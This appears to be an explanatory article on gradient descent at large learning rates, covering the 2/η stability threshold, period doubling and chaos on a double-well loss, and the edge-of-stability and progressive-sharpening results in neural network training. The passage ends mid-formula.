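# Period doubling, the edge of stability and chaos in gradient descent at large learning rates

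## What does gradient descent do when its step is too long for the curvature?

Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. A network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector w. The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data with those parameters, and training means looking for parameters that make it small. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way, works out the gradient again at the new place, and repeats:

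w → w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all the training examples at once, so the update involves no randomness. With η fixed, the formula is then a fixed rule, called a map, that turns one parameter vector into the next, and a training run applies this map repeatedly. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies gradient descent as a map rather than as an approximation of a smoother process.

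How long a step should be depends on the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move. For a single parameter, it is the second derivative of the loss, but describing it for many parameters takes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions along which the loss curves independently of the others, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in those directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that full-batch training usually brings a network's sharpness to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so this threshold, which can be derived from a simple parabola, also matters for neural networks.

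### The threshold on a parabola

Take a loss with one parameter and the same curvature λ everywhere, L(x) = ½λ(x − x*)², with its minimum at x*. The slope at x is λ(x − x*). Putting that into the update gives

new distance from the minimum = (1 − ηλ) × old distance

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same number, 1 − ηλ, called the multiplier. After t steps, the distance is the starting distance times (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. Here is what happens for λ = 10 and a start one unit above the minimum.

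| η | Multiplier | Position relative to the minimum after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Distance after 20 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.000001 | smooth approach from one side |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.000001 | damped alternation |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | 0.12 | slow alternation |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 6.7 | growing alternation |

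The runs at 0.05 and 0.15 have identical loss curves because the loss depends only on the square of the distance from the minimum. The run at 0.05 approaches the minimum from one side, while the run at 0.15 crosses it at every step. The best step size is midway between them, at η = 1/λ = 0.1, where the multiplier is zero and a single step reaches the minimum. Any larger η overshoots, but the run still converges as long as each step lands closer to the minimum than it started. That stops being true at η = 0.2. After 100 steps, the run at 0.19 is within 0.00003 of the minimum, while the run at 0.21 is nearly 14,000 units away.

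So the minimum attracts exactly when the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, or 0 < ηλ < 2. This limits the learning rate to below 2/λ for a given curvature, or equivalently the curvature to below 2/η for a given learning rate. The limit on curvature suits neural networks better, because the learning rate can stay fixed while the curvature changes as the parameters move.

The change in the loss gives the same threshold. If the slope is g, a step of −ηg changes the loss on a parabola by −ηg² + ½λη²g² = −ηg²(1 − ηλ/2), which is negative precisely when ηλ < 2. For a general loss, this expression is an upper bound on the change if λ is the greatest curvature along the step. This gives the classical guarantee, which *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) takes from optimization textbooks, that the loss falls at every step if η is below 2 divided by the sharpness. The guarantee requires the sharpness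 to stay below 2/η along the whole step, not just at the starting point.

### Why the sharpest direction sets the limit

When the loss is quadratic in many parameters, gradient descent acts independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with a separate multiplier for each direction. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, so both coordinates shrink. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89. The flat coordinate still converges, but the steep one oscillates with growing amplitude, and after 20 steps its error is 38 times its initial size. The flat direction alone would converge for any step size below 2, but the steep one requires a step size below 0.1, and the whole run diverges if either coordinate does.

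This limit slows progress along the flat direction. Just below η = 0.1, the error in that direction shrinks by only about a tenth per step. If the curvatures were 1,000 and 1, it would shrink by only about 0.2% per step just below the corresponding limit. Small steps are safe but slow, which is the usual reason to raise the learning rate towards the limit.

*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) gives the exact condition for a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. Gradient descent converges from every starting point if the step size η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, and diverges from almost every starting point if η is above it. The exceptions are starting points with no error along the directions where the curvature exceeds 2/η. Once η exceeds 2 divided by the smallest curvature, the only exception left is the minimum itself. On a real computer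 the exceptions hardly matter, because rounding introduces a small error along those directions, which then grows with each step.

This analysis applies only to directions in which the loss curves upwards. If the loss curves downwards, λ is negative and the multiplier exceeds 1 at any step size, so the run moves away without alternating. If the curvature is exactly zero, the multiplier is 1 and the run stays where it is.

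### Why lasting cycles need changing curvature

On a parabola, gradient descent either converges to the minimum or diverges, except when the step size is exactly at the threshold. The multiplier is the same at every distance from the minimum, so a deviation that grows near the minimum keeps growing. At the threshold, gradient descent alternates indefinitely between two parameter values, which is called a two-cycle. With λ = 10 and η = 0.2, for example, the multiplier is −1, and a run that starts at distance 1 jumps between 1 and −1. This two-cycle is very fragile, because a run that starts at 0.7 follows a different cycle, neighbouring runs don't draw together, and the slightest change in η makes the run converge or diverge.

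A short calculation shows what a sturdier cycle would need. Suppose gradient descent on a loss with one parameter alternates between p and q. Then q = p − ηL′(p) and p = q − ηL′(q), where L′ is the slope. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

(L′(q) − L′(p)) / (q − p) = 2/η

The left-hand side is the average curvature of the loss between the two points. So on every two-cycle, for any loss, the curvature between the two points averages exactly 2/η. A parabola has constant curvature, so it meets this condition only if that curvature equals 2/η. If the curvature at a minimum is above 2/η, a two-cycle around that minimum must also span a region where the curvature is below 2/η. In a valley that curves sharply at the bottom and less further up both sides, overshoots grow near the bottom. Further out, the slope is too small to widen them further, so the swings can settle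 at a size where the two effects balance. If the curvature instead increases up both sides, the overshoots keep growing. Hofmann points out that the quadratic approximation determines the first threshold, but what happens beyond it depends on the full shape of the loss.

In dynamical systems theory, a fixed point is a value that the map sends to itself. The fixed points of gradient descent are the points where the gradient is zero, including all the minima. In one dimension, a fixed point's multiplier is the derivative of the map there, 1 − ηL″, where L″ is the local curvature. A cycle's multiplier is the product of the map's derivatives at all its points. The cycle attracts nearby runs when this product is below 1 in absolute value, even if the map pushes runs apart at one of its points. An attractor is a set of values that runs approach and then stay near, and its basin is the set of starting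 points from which they do so.

A multiplier describes gradient descent only near a fixed point, so a stable minimum may not attract every run. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) shows this for logistic regression on data that no line can separate perfectly. For any step size from just over half the threshold up to the threshold, and for any period of two or more, the paper constructs a one-parameter dataset on which some run settles into a stable cycle of that period. Below the threshold, the minimum still attracts every run that starts close enough to it, but a run that starts further away can settle into the cycle instead. The 2/η rule is therefore exact on a parabola, but on other losses it describes only small deviations from the minimum.

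### Why the continuous version never cycles

Gradient flow is the path that gradient descent follows in the limit of infinitely small steps, given by dw/dt = −∇L(w). The lecture text *Global Dynamics of Gradient Systems* (2022) uses the chain rule to show that the loss changes along this path at the rate −|∇L(w)|². The loss therefore falls everywhere except where the gradient is zero, and there w stops moving. Once w has moved, it can't return to an earlier point, because the loss there was higher. *On the existence of limit cycles* (Durey, 2020) states as a theorem that such systems have no closed orbits.

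*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) explains that gradient descent is the explicit Euler method, the crudest numerical approximation to this flow. Each step moves in a straight line for a time η, as though the slope stayed at its current value. On the parabola, the flow multiplies the distance to the minimum by e^(−ηλ) over that time, a factor always between 0 and 1. When ηλ = 0.5, the flow's factor is 0.61 and gradient descent's is 0.5, so the approximation is fair. When ηλ = 2.1, the flow's factor is 0.12 and gradient descent's is −1.1. The flow slows down as it nears the minimum and never crosses it, but a finite step can jump past it. Cycles and everything beyond them are therefore effects of the finite step, and a theory of training that starts from gradient flow excludes them from the start.

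### From one point to two, and on to chaos

The standard example of what a map can do once its fixed point stops attracting is the logistic map,

x → r x(1 − x)

with x between 0 and 1 and r between 0 and 4. The biologist Robert May made it famous in 1976 as a model of an animal population from one generation to the next: x is the population as a share of the largest possible one, and r sets how fast it breeds. It is also gradient descent in disguise. On the function L(x) = x³/3 − x²/2, which has a valley at x = 1 with curvature 1 there, a step of gradient descent is the logistic map with r = 1 + η, once x has been rescaled. The curvature of this function rises steadily from left to right, so it has the variation that a parabola lacks.

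For r between 1 and 3 the logistic map has an attracting fixed point at 1 − 1/r, whose multiplier is 2 − r. At r = 3 the multiplier reaches −1, just as it does for gradient descent at ηλ = 2. Just past r = 3, the iterates stay bounded and settle into a two-cycle, which at r = 3.3 alternates between about 0.479 and 0.824. The derivatives at those points are roughly 0.14 and −2.14. The second derivative alone would drive nearby runs apart, but the cycle attracts because the product of the two is about −0.29, which is less than 1 in magnitude. This change is called period doubling. A fixed point or cycle loses its stability as its multiplier passes −1, and a cycle of twice the period appears. In the logistic map the two points of the new cycle separate gradually from the fixed point as r rises, so at first the iterates settle close to it.

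The two-cycle has its own multiplier, which falls to −1 at r = 1 + √6, or about 3.449. A stable four-cycle replaces it there, followed by an eight-cycle at about 3.544 and a sixteen-cycle at about 3.564. The two-cycle is stable over an interval of r 4.75 times as long as the four-cycle's, which is 4.66 times as long as the eight-cycle's, and the ratio tends to 4.669. Mitchell Feigenbaum, a physicist, discovered in the 1970s that the same number appears for essentially every smooth map whose graph has a single rounded hump, which is why a loss function can go through the same cascade as an insect population. Because the intervals shrink at this rate, infinitely many doublings occur before r reaches about 3.570.

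Beyond that point the map is still deterministic, but most values of r produce chaos. The motion stays bounded but never repeats, and tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average exponential rate at which two nearby runs separate. It is the long-run average of the logarithm of the absolute value of the map's derivative at each point the run visits. On the two-cycle at r = 3.3 it is about −0.62, so nearby runs converge. At r = 4 it is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a small gap doubles at each step on average, and a difference of one part in ten billion grows to the size of the whole interval in about 33 steps. Stable cycles return in windows between the chaotic values of r. The widest, with a cycle of period three, starts near r = 3.828.

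Gradient descent can also be chaotic at step sizes below the threshold where the minimum loses its stability. A 1975 theorem by Li and Yorke links cycles of period three to chaotic runs, and *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* uses it to point out that these runs can occur on any dataset that has a three-cycle below the threshold.

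## How does one minimum turn into a cycle and then into chaos?

The function that turns gradient descent into the logistic map would make an odd training loss, because it falls without limit to the left of its valley. Hofmann works instead with the double well, L(x) = ¼(x² − 1)², which never drops below zero. It has two minima, at x = 1 and x = −1, and a barrier of height ¼ between them at x = 0. The slope is x(x² − 1), so gradient descent becomes

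x → x − ηx(x² − 1)

Consider a very small neural network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If both weights start at the same value x and the network is trained to output 1 for an input of 1, the weights stay equal and each also follows this same update.

The curvature of the double well is 3x² − 1. It equals 2 at both minima, so ηλ reaches the threshold of 2 at η = 1. The curvature increases outwards from each minimum and decreases towards the barrier. The table gives the long-run outcome for typical runs that start close enough to the minima not to diverge at once.

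| Learning rate η | Where the run ends up | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.828 | at one minimum | falls at every step, to zero |
| 0.828 to 1 | at one minimum | reaches zero but may rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | on two points around one minimum | alternates between two positive values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | on 4, 8, 16, … points around one minimum | repeats with the same period |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | mostly in a chaotic band around one minimum | varies irregularly |
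| 1.598 to 2 | mostly in a chaotic band that covers both minima | varies irregularly |
| above 2 | nowhere | grows without limit |

### Learning rates below 1

The loss depends on x only through r = x² − 1, since L = r²/4. Squaring the update and subtracting 1 shows that a step multiplies r by

q = η²r² + (η² − 2η)r + 1 − 2η

so the loss falls whenever q lies between −1 and 1. Over the range of starting points that don't diverge, q never exceeds 1, and only the lower bound can fail. As a function of r, q is a parabola whose lowest value is −η − η²/4. This stays at or above −1 as long as η² + 4η − 4 ≤ 0, which means η ≤ 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.828. Up to that learning rate, no step raises the loss.

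For η between 0.828 and 1, the minima still attract, but some steps increase the loss. At η = 0.9, a run that starts at 1.269 jumps over the minimum to 0.571, and the loss rises from 0.093 to 0.113. The next step lands at 0.918 and lowers the loss to 0.006. The loss doesn't rise this way in runs that start close to a minimum, because q is near 1 − 2η there. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, call this the catapult phase. They analyse the same map in a different coordinate and prove that almost every starting point within the range converges for all η up to 1.

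The range ends at |x| = √(1 + 2/η). A run at exactly that distance alternates between x and −x forever. From any point further out, each step lands further from zero than the one before.

Even where both minima are stable, a large step can change which one a run reaches. Each step multiplies x by 1 − η(x² − 1), which is negative when x² exceeds 1 + 1/η, so a run that starts beyond that point crosses to the other side of 0 on its first step. At η = 0.5, this happens for starts beyond x = 1.73, and runs diverge from starts beyond 2.24. A run that starts at 1.7 stays on the right and converges to 1. From x = 2, the slope is 6, so the step is −3 and the run lands exactly on the minimum at −1. A run that starts at 2.2 crosses to −2.02, crosses back to 1.11 and converges to 1. Gradient flow would take all three starts to 1, since it can't cross the barrier between the minima.

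### Two points instead of one

At either minimum the multiplier is 1 − 2η, which falls below −1 when η exceeds 1. At η = 1.1 it is −1.2. If gradient descent starts at 1.01, its signed distances from the minimum over the next three steps are −0.012, 0.014 and −0.018, so the overshoots grow. They soon stop growing, at a size that can be calculated exactly.

Suppose the run alternates between p and q, both positive. The previous section found that the curvature between the two points of any two-cycle averages 2/η. For this loss, that condition becomes

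p² + pq + q² = 1 + 2/η

Adding the two update equations, instead of subtracting them, and dividing by p + q gives p² − pq + q² = 1. The difference between these two results is 2pq = 2/η, so pq = 1/η. It follows that (p + q)² = 1 + 3/η and (p − q)² = 1 − 1/η, and the two points are

½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

Below η = 1 the second square root is not real, so there is no such cycle. Above it, the gap between the points is √(1 − 1/η), which grows quickly from zero. A learning rate 1% above the threshold gives a gap of 0.1. A mirror-image cycle surrounds the minimum at −1.

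At η = 1.1, where 2/η is 1.82, the two points have these properties:

| | Inner point | Outer point |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.815 | 1.116 |
| Sharpness | 0.99 | 2.74 |
| Derivative of the map | −0.09 | −2.01 |
| Loss | 0.028 | 0.015 |

The sharpness is below the threshold of 2/η at one point and well above it at the other. This holds for every two-cycle in either well of this loss, whatever the learning rate, because the curvature rises steadily from the inner point to the outer one and averages exactly 2/η between them. Someone who measured the sharpness at only one step could therefore wrongly conclude that the run was safely converging or about to diverge.

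Multiplying the two derivatives gives the cycle's multiplier, 0.18. A small deviation from the cycle therefore shrinks to 18% of its size every two steps, even though the step from the outer point doubles it. For general η, substituting the formulas for p and q gives a multiplier of 9 − 2(1 + η)². This is 1 when the cycle first appears at η = 1 and falls to −1 at η = √5 − 1, about 1.236. Convergence to the cycle is fastest at η ≈ 1.121, where the multiplier is zero.

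Gradient descent no longer converges to the minimum, and the loss stops falling and alternates between 0.028 and 0.015. The midpoint of the two positions in the cycle is 0.965, on the flatter side of the minimum, and the loss there is about 0.001. Averaging the positions would therefore remove most of the remaining loss but not all of it. Lowering η below 1 would make the minimum stable again, and the run would converge to it.

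### From four points to a band

At η = √5 − 1 the two-cycle loses stability in the same way the minimum did, and a four-cycle replaces it. Farid plots the last 40 iterates of runs on this loss and finds a two-cycle at η = 1.05 and a four-cycle at η = 1.27. Iterating the update at 1.27 gives the four points 1.168, 0.628, 1.111 and 0.780, in that order. The iterates still alternate between the two sides of the minimum, but they now repeat every four steps instead of every two.

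Hofmann calculates the later doublings numerically, since there are no short formulas for them. The four-cycle attracts up to η = 1.2880, the eight-cycle up to 1.2992, the sixteen-cycle up to 1.3016 and the 32-cycle up to 1.3021. The infinite sequence ends at about 1.3023. The two-cycle's interval is 4.54 times as long as the four-cycle's, and the next three ratios are 4.64, 4.66 and 4.67, so they approach Feigenbaum's 4.669 as the logistic map's ratios do. All the later doublings happen less than 0.07 above the learning rate at which the four-cycle appears. Someone who raised η in steps of 0.1 would go from a two-cycle at 1.2 to the edge of chaos at 1.3 and could easily miss these doublings.

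When η is above 1.3023, the run can be chaotic. Just above that value, it still alternates between the inner and outer sides of the minimum, though it lands at a new point each time. At η = 1.5 it no longer always alternates. A run from 1.242 goes to 0.230, 0.557, 1.133 and 0.650, landing on the inner side twice in a row. The point 0.230 is high on the side of the barrier, where the loss curves downwards.

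The shape of the map limits this wandering. For x > 0, the next position has a single maximum as a function of x, at the turning point x = √((1 + η)/(3η)), where the derivative 1 + η − 3ηx² is zero. Within the well, a step from the turning point lands the furthest out, and the next step lands at the lowest point the run can reach. At η = 1.5 these limits are 1.242 and 0.230. The run now ends up in a band around one minimum. The band's edges are as definite as the two points of the cycle were, but the run's position inside it is predictable only for a short time.

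As in the logistic map, the chaotic range has windows with stable cycles. Chen and colleagues prove that chaos in Li and Yorke's sense begins at a threshold learning rate between 1 and 2 and persists up to 2. Chaos in this sense requires cycles of every period and an uncountable set of starting points whose runs repeatedly come close together and separate again. Chen and colleagues also show that whenever a stable cycle exists, almost every run settles into it. Their theorem therefore doesn't imply that a typical run looks irregular at every η in this range.

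### When the two wells join

The band widens as η grows, and a run leaves its well if it lands beyond √(1 + 1/η), where the next step changes the sign of x. A step from inside the well can land at most ⅔(1 + η) times as far out as the turning point, and √(1 + 1/η) is √3 times the turning point. Crossing is therefore impossible when ⅔(1 + η) ≤ √3, or η ≤ 3√3/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598. Farid observes the hopping at about the same value in simulation. At η = 1.7, a step from inside the right-hand well can land as far out as 1.310, and the next step then goes to −0.283.

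Below η = 1, a run can change wells only in its first steps, and only if it starts far out. It then converges to a minimum and stays there. Above η = 1.598, even a run that starts right beside a minimum can cross the barrier and later cross back. The two bands have merged into one that covers both minima, so the well where a run started no longer determines which well it will be in later. Reducing η to 0.5 would then make the run converge to the minimum on whichever side it was on at that step.

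### The exact solution at η = 2

At η = 2 the update is x → 3x − 2x³. Writing x = √2 sin φ and using the identity sin 3φ = 3 sin φ − 4 sin³ φ turns it into

√2 sin φ → √2 sin 3φ

Each step triples an angle, so the position after t steps is √2 sin(3ᵗφ), where φ is the starting angle, and can be computed without iterating. The run is still chaotic, because tripling the angle also triples any small error in it. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 3, or about 1.10, and an error of one part in ten billion grows to full size in about 21 steps. The formula is exact, but using it for a distant step requires knowing the starting angle to very many digits.

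The formula also gives the long-run statistics. A typical run is spread evenly over all angles, so it spends equal time in both wells and lands most often near the ends of its range, at about ±1.414. Only about 13% of its steps land within 0.1 of a minimum. The loss averages 0.125, half the height of the barrier. Every update still moves against the gradient, but the process as a whole no longer does much to reduce the loss.

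At η = 2, the furthest point a run inside the band can reach, which grows with η, is √2. The distance beyond which runs diverge, √(1 + 2/η), has shrunk to the same value. Above η = 2 the furthest point lies beyond this limit, so a run that lands close enough to a turning point leaves the band and diverges. At η = 2.1, for example, the limit is 1.40, and a run that reaches the turning point at 0.701 goes next to 1.45, then to −1.90, 8.6 and about −1,307. Chen and colleagues prove that almost every run diverges for every η above 2. The exceptions include runs that start exactly on a minimum or on one of the unstable cycles. Just above 2, the region around each turning point from which runs escape is small, so a run may wander inside the old band for a long time before it diverges.

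Divergence thus comes at twice the learning rate at which the minima lose their stability. On a parabola the two happen together.

### Why other losses follow the same order

The double well was chosen because it is easy to solve, but several parts of its sequence of events also occur with other losses. Up to η = 1.598, gradient descent in one well is a map with a single rounded hump, like the logistic map.

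The main tool for studying such maps is an expression called the Schwarzian derivative. For a map f it is

Sf = f‴/f′ − (3/2)(f″/f′)²

where the primes count derivatives. Its meaning is far from obvious. San Martín and Correa (2024), in *On the Use of the Schwarzian derivative in Real One-Dimensional Dynamics*, trace its usefulness to a simple property of the map's steepness, the absolute value of f′. If Sf is negative everywhere, the steepness can't have a local minimum except where it is zero. Between two places where the map is steep, it can be gentler only if it flattens out completely somewhere on the way. The property also passes to the map that takes two steps at once, or three, or any number. This follows from the chain rule, because the Schwarzian derivative of a two-step map is a sum of negative terms.

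David Singer used this in 1978 to prove a theorem about attracting cycles. Suppose a cycle of period n attracts nearby runs, and consider the map that takes n steps at once. Each point of the cycle is a fixed point of this map, with steepness below 1. The cycle attracts every starting point in some interval around that fixed point. At the ends of the interval the steepness must be at least 1, because runs there don't move inwards. If Sf is negative, the steepness can be lower in the middle than at both ends only if the n-step map has a turning point in between. The map must therefore have one, unless the interval reaches the edge of the map's whole range. The run from that turning point passes through a turning point of f itself.

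An attracting cycle therefore attracts a turning point, so a map with only one turning point can have only one attracting cycle, apart from any that attracts an edge. One run that starts at the turning point is enough to find it. Hofmann calculates that the double well's map has a negative Schwarzian derivative at every η, and plots the map's whole diagram of cycles and chaos from runs that start at its two turning points, one in each well.

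Below η = 1, each of the two minima attracts one of the two turning points, which leaves none for a stable cycle to attract. A stable cycle therefore can't coexist with the stable minima here, though it can coexist with a stable minimum in logistic regression. Whether coexistence is possible depends on the loss, and Singer's theorem gives conditions that rule it out.

The Schwarzian derivative also determines how a cycle begins. When the multiplier of a minimum is exactly −1, two steps together change a small deviation d into approximately d + (Sf/3)d³. If Sf is negative there, the deviation shrinks, and just past the threshold a small stable cycle forms around the minimum. If Sf is positive, the deviation grows and there is no small cycle to catch the run. Expressed through the loss, the condition for a stable cycle is

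3(L‴)² > L″L⁗

with all the derivatives taken at the minimum. The double well satisfies it easily, with 108 against 12. So a loss doesn't have to become flatter on both sides of a minimum for the overshoots to settle. It is enough that the curvature changes fast enough from one side to the other. A valley that is symmetric and grows steeper both ways, such as ½x² + x⁴, fails the condition.

The common ratio of 4.669 comes from a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Near the turning point, the two-step map has a single rounded hump like the full map's, but smaller and upside down. When the two-cycle becomes unstable, this small hump goes through the same change as the full map did when the minimum became unstable. The four-step map has an even smaller hump inside that one, and the pattern continues, with each hump eventually about 2.5 times smaller than the last. When magnified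 to the same size, successive humps from quite different losses approach the same limiting shape, which determines the ratio. Oscar Lanford completed the first proof in 1982, with the help of a computer. The argument applies only when the top of the hump is rounded like a parabola, and other kinds of top have other ratios.

The values of the thresholds depend on the loss. Hofmann replaces x² with x²ⁿ, which corresponds to a product of 2n equal weights instead of two, and rescales η so that the minimum still loses its stability at 1. As n goes to infinity, the range in which the loss always falls ends at 0.722 instead of 0.828, the two-cycle lasts until 1.252 instead of 1.236, and the doublings accumulate at 1.327 instead of 1.302. The order is the same and the values are close, but the sequence ends differently because in this limit every run that starts at a nonzero point stays bounded at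 every learning rate.

*Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) takes a broad bowl, x⁴/4, and adds a fine ripple that covers it with small wells, each about 0.006 wide. The minimum of the central small well should lose stability at a learning rate of 0.002. In the simulations, gradient descent follows a two-cycle at 0.0025, and chaos begins at about 0.0035. That is 1.75 times the first threshold, compared with 1.30 times in the double well. As in the double well, chaos starts inside a single well, before the steps are long enough to carry the run out of it.

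Singer's theorem applies to maps of a single variable, so it can't guarantee the same sequence for a network with many parameters.

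## Do neural networks drive themselves to the threshold?

The minima of the double well have a fixed curvature, so gradient descent crosses the threshold there only if someone raises the learning rate. In a neural network, the curvature can rise as it trains, so gradient descent can reach the threshold at a fixed learning rate. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent at many fixed learning rates and tracked the sharpness. They report that the sharpness tends to rise during training, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reaches about 2/η, it hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly, which they call the edge of stability.

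### Measuring sharpness in a large network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, which classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each hidden unit applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The network has 656,810 parameters, so its Hessian has about 431 billion entries, far too many to compute repeatedly during training.

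A program can find the sharpness using only the matrix's product with a chosen vector v, without computing the whole matrix. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. The program can approximate it by computing the gradient at two nearby points along v and dividing the difference by the distance between them. Automatic differentiation, the technique used to compute the gradient, gives the product exactly and takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

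Power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the vector's component along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 200 and 100 and the vector starts with equal components along both. After ten rounds the second component is about a thousandth of the first. If the eigenvalues are 200 and 190, the second component is still 60% of the first, but the curvature along the vector is already 197. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so it can return a large negative eigenvalue instead of the largest positive one. The Lanczos method also multiplies vectors by the Hessian, but it keeps all the vectors and finds the combination of them with the greatest curvature,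 which usually takes fewer rounds.

Every product still requires a pass through the data, so Cohen and colleagues computed the sharpness on 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for their largest image experiments.

### A rise and then a plateau

Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network on 5,000 images until it classified 99% of them correctly. In one run they used squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 2/600, so the threshold was 600. The sharpness dipped briefly, then rose for the rest of training without reaching 600.

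At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as they do on a parabola beyond the threshold. The loss kept falling for about 215 steps, while the swings were too small to affect it much, and then spiked. The run didn't diverge, and the next section explains why. The loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, and the sharpness stayed just above 200.

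Other learning rates also produced a plateau near 2/η each time. The plateau was barely above this threshold with squared error, and slightly but visibly above it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

Cohen and colleagues also plotted the sharpness against the number of steps multiplied by η, which gives the equivalent time under gradient flow. The curves for different learning rates coincided until each reached its own threshold, so at first the runs all follow the gradient flow path, at different speeds. The sharpness also rises under gradient flow, but gradient flow has no threshold, so only the plateau depends on taking finite steps.

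Cohen and colleagues confirmed that the tendency to sharpen continues on the plateau by changing the learning rate mid-run. They trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness hovered near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped rising only near the new threshold of 300. They saw the same response in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and with both losses.

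The sharpness also follows the stability threshold when momentum shifts it. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. When that fraction is 0.9, the threshold on a parabola is 3.8/η for Polyak momentum and about 1.36/η for Nesterov momentum. In each case, the sharpness rose to the matching threshold and then levelled off or oscillated around it.

### How general the pattern is

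On the small CIFAR-10 task, Cohen and colleagues reproduced the pattern in eleven networks, some fully connected and some convolutional, with several kinds of unit and with both losses. They also found it in a 20-layer linear network and in a small transformer, the design behind language models, trained on Wikipedia text. They then trained three standard image classifiers on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Two are versions of VGG, a convolutional design. One of these uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and the other does not. The third classifier is a ResNet, whose connections can skip layers.

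| Network | Sharpness at the start | Highest sharpness under gradient flow | Training accuracy at the end of that run | Steps to that accuracy at a stable learning rate | Steps at a larger learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 6.4 | 2,228 | 99% | at least 16,622 | 329 |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2,462 | 37.1% | at least 9,876 | 355 |
| ResNet | 1.07 | 761 | 43.2% | at least 26,923 | 99 |

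The last two gradient flow runs ended early because they became too slow to compute, so the sharpness might have gone higher. For the first network, the learning rate would have to be below 2/2,228, or about 0.0009, to never reach the threshold. The faster run used a learning rate of 0.16 and finished in a fiftieth of the steps. A small enough learning rate can keep training below the threshold, but networks like these would then take so long to train that any practical learning rate reaches it.

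Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in shallow or wide networks and on small or easy datasets. When they fitted a small network to 20 points on a polynomial curve, the sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for a polynomial of degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. When the total rise is small, the sharpness never reaches the threshold at many ordinary learning rates. Some networks with batch normalization and squared error instead start out very sharp and flatten abruptly. In some networks whose units have a kink in their response, the plateau begins slightly below 2/η.

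### Why sharpness falls late under cross-entropy

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With this loss the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, even under gradient flow. For two classes, each example's contribution to the Hessian is approximately

p(1 − p) × (gradient of the output)(gradient of the output)ᵀ

where p is the probability of the correct class. The first factor is the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's output, and the second measures how sensitive the output is to the parameters. When p is 0.5 the first factor is 0.25, but at 0.99 it is only about 0.01. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, training can lower the loss further just by making the predictions more confident, which shrinks this factor.

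Cohen and colleagues measured the second factor separately, and its largest eigenvalue kept rising until the end of training. The network's output therefore keeps growing more sensitive while the loss flattens. With squared error the first factor is always 1, so no such drop appears.

### What makes the sharpness rise?

Cohen and colleagues wrote that they didn't know why progressive sharpening occurs. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) states that a small step raises the sharpness S when −⟨∇L, ∇S⟩ is positive, meaning that moving in the direction that lowers the loss also increases the curvature. This condition restates the rise but doesn't explain it. Yoo, Song and Yun point out in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) that a leading theory of the plateau, by Damian and colleagues, assumes that this condition holds.

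The two-weight network of the previous section shows how the rise can happen. With weights a and b, its output is ab and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². If both weights start at 0.1, training has to enlarge them. A small change in a changes the output by b times as much, and vice versa, so the output becomes more sensitive to each weight as the weights grow. When both weights equal x, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 − x² and 3x² − 1. Even in this network, the larger eigenvalue dips early, from 0.99 to 0.5, before climbing to 2 at the minimum.

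The same calculation suggests why depth and the task matter. If D equal weights multiply together to produce a target y, the sharpness at the minimum is D·y^(2 − 2/D). For a target of 4, this gives 8 with two weights, 19 with three and 32 with four. If the target is 0, the weights don't have to grow. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington, 2022) shows that, for a target of 0, the two-weight network can converge only if its curvature falls.

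Yoo and colleagues extend this reasoning to real data. Their network has one unit per layer and no nonlinearity, but it takes many inputs and learns from N examples. They define a dataset's difficulty, Q, as the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a plain linear model would fit every label. If the two layers of a two-layer network have equal size, in a sense the paper makes precise, the sharpness at a minimum is at least

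(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q) / N

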